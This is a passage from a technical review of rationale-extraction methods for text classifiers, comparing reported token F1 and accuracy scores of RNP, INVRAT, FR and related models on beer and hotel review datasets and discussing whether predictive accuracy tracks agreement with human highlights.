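In one set of results that Jiang and colleagues list for the correlated beer reviews, INVRAT scored higher than RNP in seven of nine comparisons. At a selection rate of 10%, INVRAT's F1 was 36.2 on appearance, 40.1 on aroma and 39.5 on palate, compared with 23.6, 37.6 and 24.0 for RNP. But when Liu and colleagues trained RNP to select rationales of about the same length, RNP scored 60.0, 43.5 and 52.4. They didn't rerun INVRAT, so its earlier advantage may be due to a weak baseline.

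### Judging what remains

The 2024 proposal by Liu and colleagues drops MMI and looks at the text that remains after removing the rationale. If the rationale is about taste, the remaining review still contains the appearance passage, and the prediction of the appearance rating shouldn't change. Removing irrelevant words shouldn't change it either. Only removing the appearance passage should, so the selector learns to maximize

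KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X without Z))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section. One predictor estimates both probabilities, from the full review and from the review without the rationale. Since it never trains on the rationale alone, a strict select-then-predict model would need another predictor trained on the finished selections.

Correlates score the same as noise under this criterion only while the real evidence remains in the text. In the brand example, removing the taste passage gives an average divergence of zero, removing the appearance passage gives 0.33 bits, and removing both gives 0.53 bits. After selecting the appearance passage, the selector can therefore still increase the divergence by adding the taste passage, and only the length limit prevents it from doing so.

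A drinker chooses the appearance rating and writes the review after the same experience, so praise for the taste can provide information about the appearance rating even if the appearance passage is vague. The argument also wrongly assumes that the appearance passage contains all the review's information about that rating.

However, the criterion works well in practice. The table compares its token F1 with RNP's, averaged over five seeds. The beer reviews are the original, correlated ones.

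| Dataset | 10%: RNP, new criterion | 20%: RNP, new criterion | 30%: RNP, new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 60.0, 65.7 | 73.5, 84.1 | 70.3, 73.5 |
| Beer aroma | 43.5, 68.1 | 67.7, 73.6 | 53.9, 61.2 |
| Beer palate | 52.4, 63.5 | 47.0, 54.1 | 34.0, 43.0 |
| Hotel location | 51.4, 54.4 | 47.0, 48.6 | 28.2, 39.5 |
| Hotel service | 43.1, 46.3 | 40.4, 44.0 | 21.1, 35.8 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6, 36.6 | 30.1, 31.7 | 23.2, 28.9 |

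The new criterion scores higher in all 18 comparisons, by 1.0 to 24.6 points. Five of the gains are above 10 points. Three of those are in settings where RNP's standard deviation was also above 10 points, so the benefit here too probably comes partly from avoiding failed runs. The other two, on appearance at 20% and palate at 10%, are in settings where RNP's scores hardly varied.

### Accuracy and agreement across models

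The evidence seems to conflict on whether models that predict more accurately also agree better with human highlights. If they do, researchers could choose a good extractor without any highlights. DeYoung and colleagues found that training RNP on highlights often improved agreement, but the improvement didn't seem strongly related to predictive performance. Paranjape and colleagues report a positive correlation between agreement and predictive performance.

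On MultiRC and FEVER, ranking Paranjape and colleagues' four label-only models by label F1 gives the same order as ranking them by token F1. The rankings differ on movie reviews, where the baseline with the best label F1 has the worst token F1.

Both findings can be true because the two studies varied different things. A selector trained on highlights learns directly which text to pick, even when the labels hardly depend on that choice. Among models that learn only from labels, a selector that trains badly can lose both label information and human-marked text, which produces a positive correlation between accuracy and agreement. Rationale length can produce a negative one. When Paranjape and colleagues allowed longer rationales on FEVER, accuracy rose but agreement fell. They also tuned their models for agreement, so their results don't show how models tuned for accuracy would have performed.

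Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ enormously in agreement. On the hotel reviews, Jiang and colleagues report these label accuracies and token F1 scores:

| Model | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR with BERT | 98.5, 14.1 | 99.5, 25.0 | 100.0, 27.4 |
| RNP with BERT | 98.0, 48.5 | 99.5, 35.8 | 100.0, 45.2 |
| YOFO, which reads the full text | 98.0, 58.0 | 99.5, 57.9 | 100.0, 52.1 |

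On location, FR is the most accurate of the three models by one review out of 200, but its F1 is not far above the score of about 9 expected from choosing words at random. On cleanliness, all three models classify every review correctly, so they can't be ranked by accuracy.

Validation accuracy is more useful for rejecting bad models than for choosing among good ones. In Plyler and colleagues' hotel experiments, a version that replaced words with their antonyms had the lowest validation accuracy, 69.8%, and the lowest F1, 11.8, so accuracy would have ruled it out. But the version with new text for the same label had the highest accuracy, 80.6%, and its F1 was eight points lower than the counterfactual version's.

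More validation data of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because it would contain the same correlations. In Plyler and colleagues' palate reviews, the correlations raised an ordinary extractor's accuracy but made it worse at finding the right passage. It had an accuracy of 82.7% and an F1 of 31.3 on the correlated reviews, compared with 68.6% and 42.0 on the less correlated ones.

A more informative test would use reviews with conflicting ratings. If a beer smells good but looks bad, an extractor that relies on praise for the smell will predict the wrong appearance rating. This test needs ratings for several aspects but no highlights. It wouldn't detect when an extractor selects only part of the evidence, because a single phrase about the appearance would be enough for a correct prediction.
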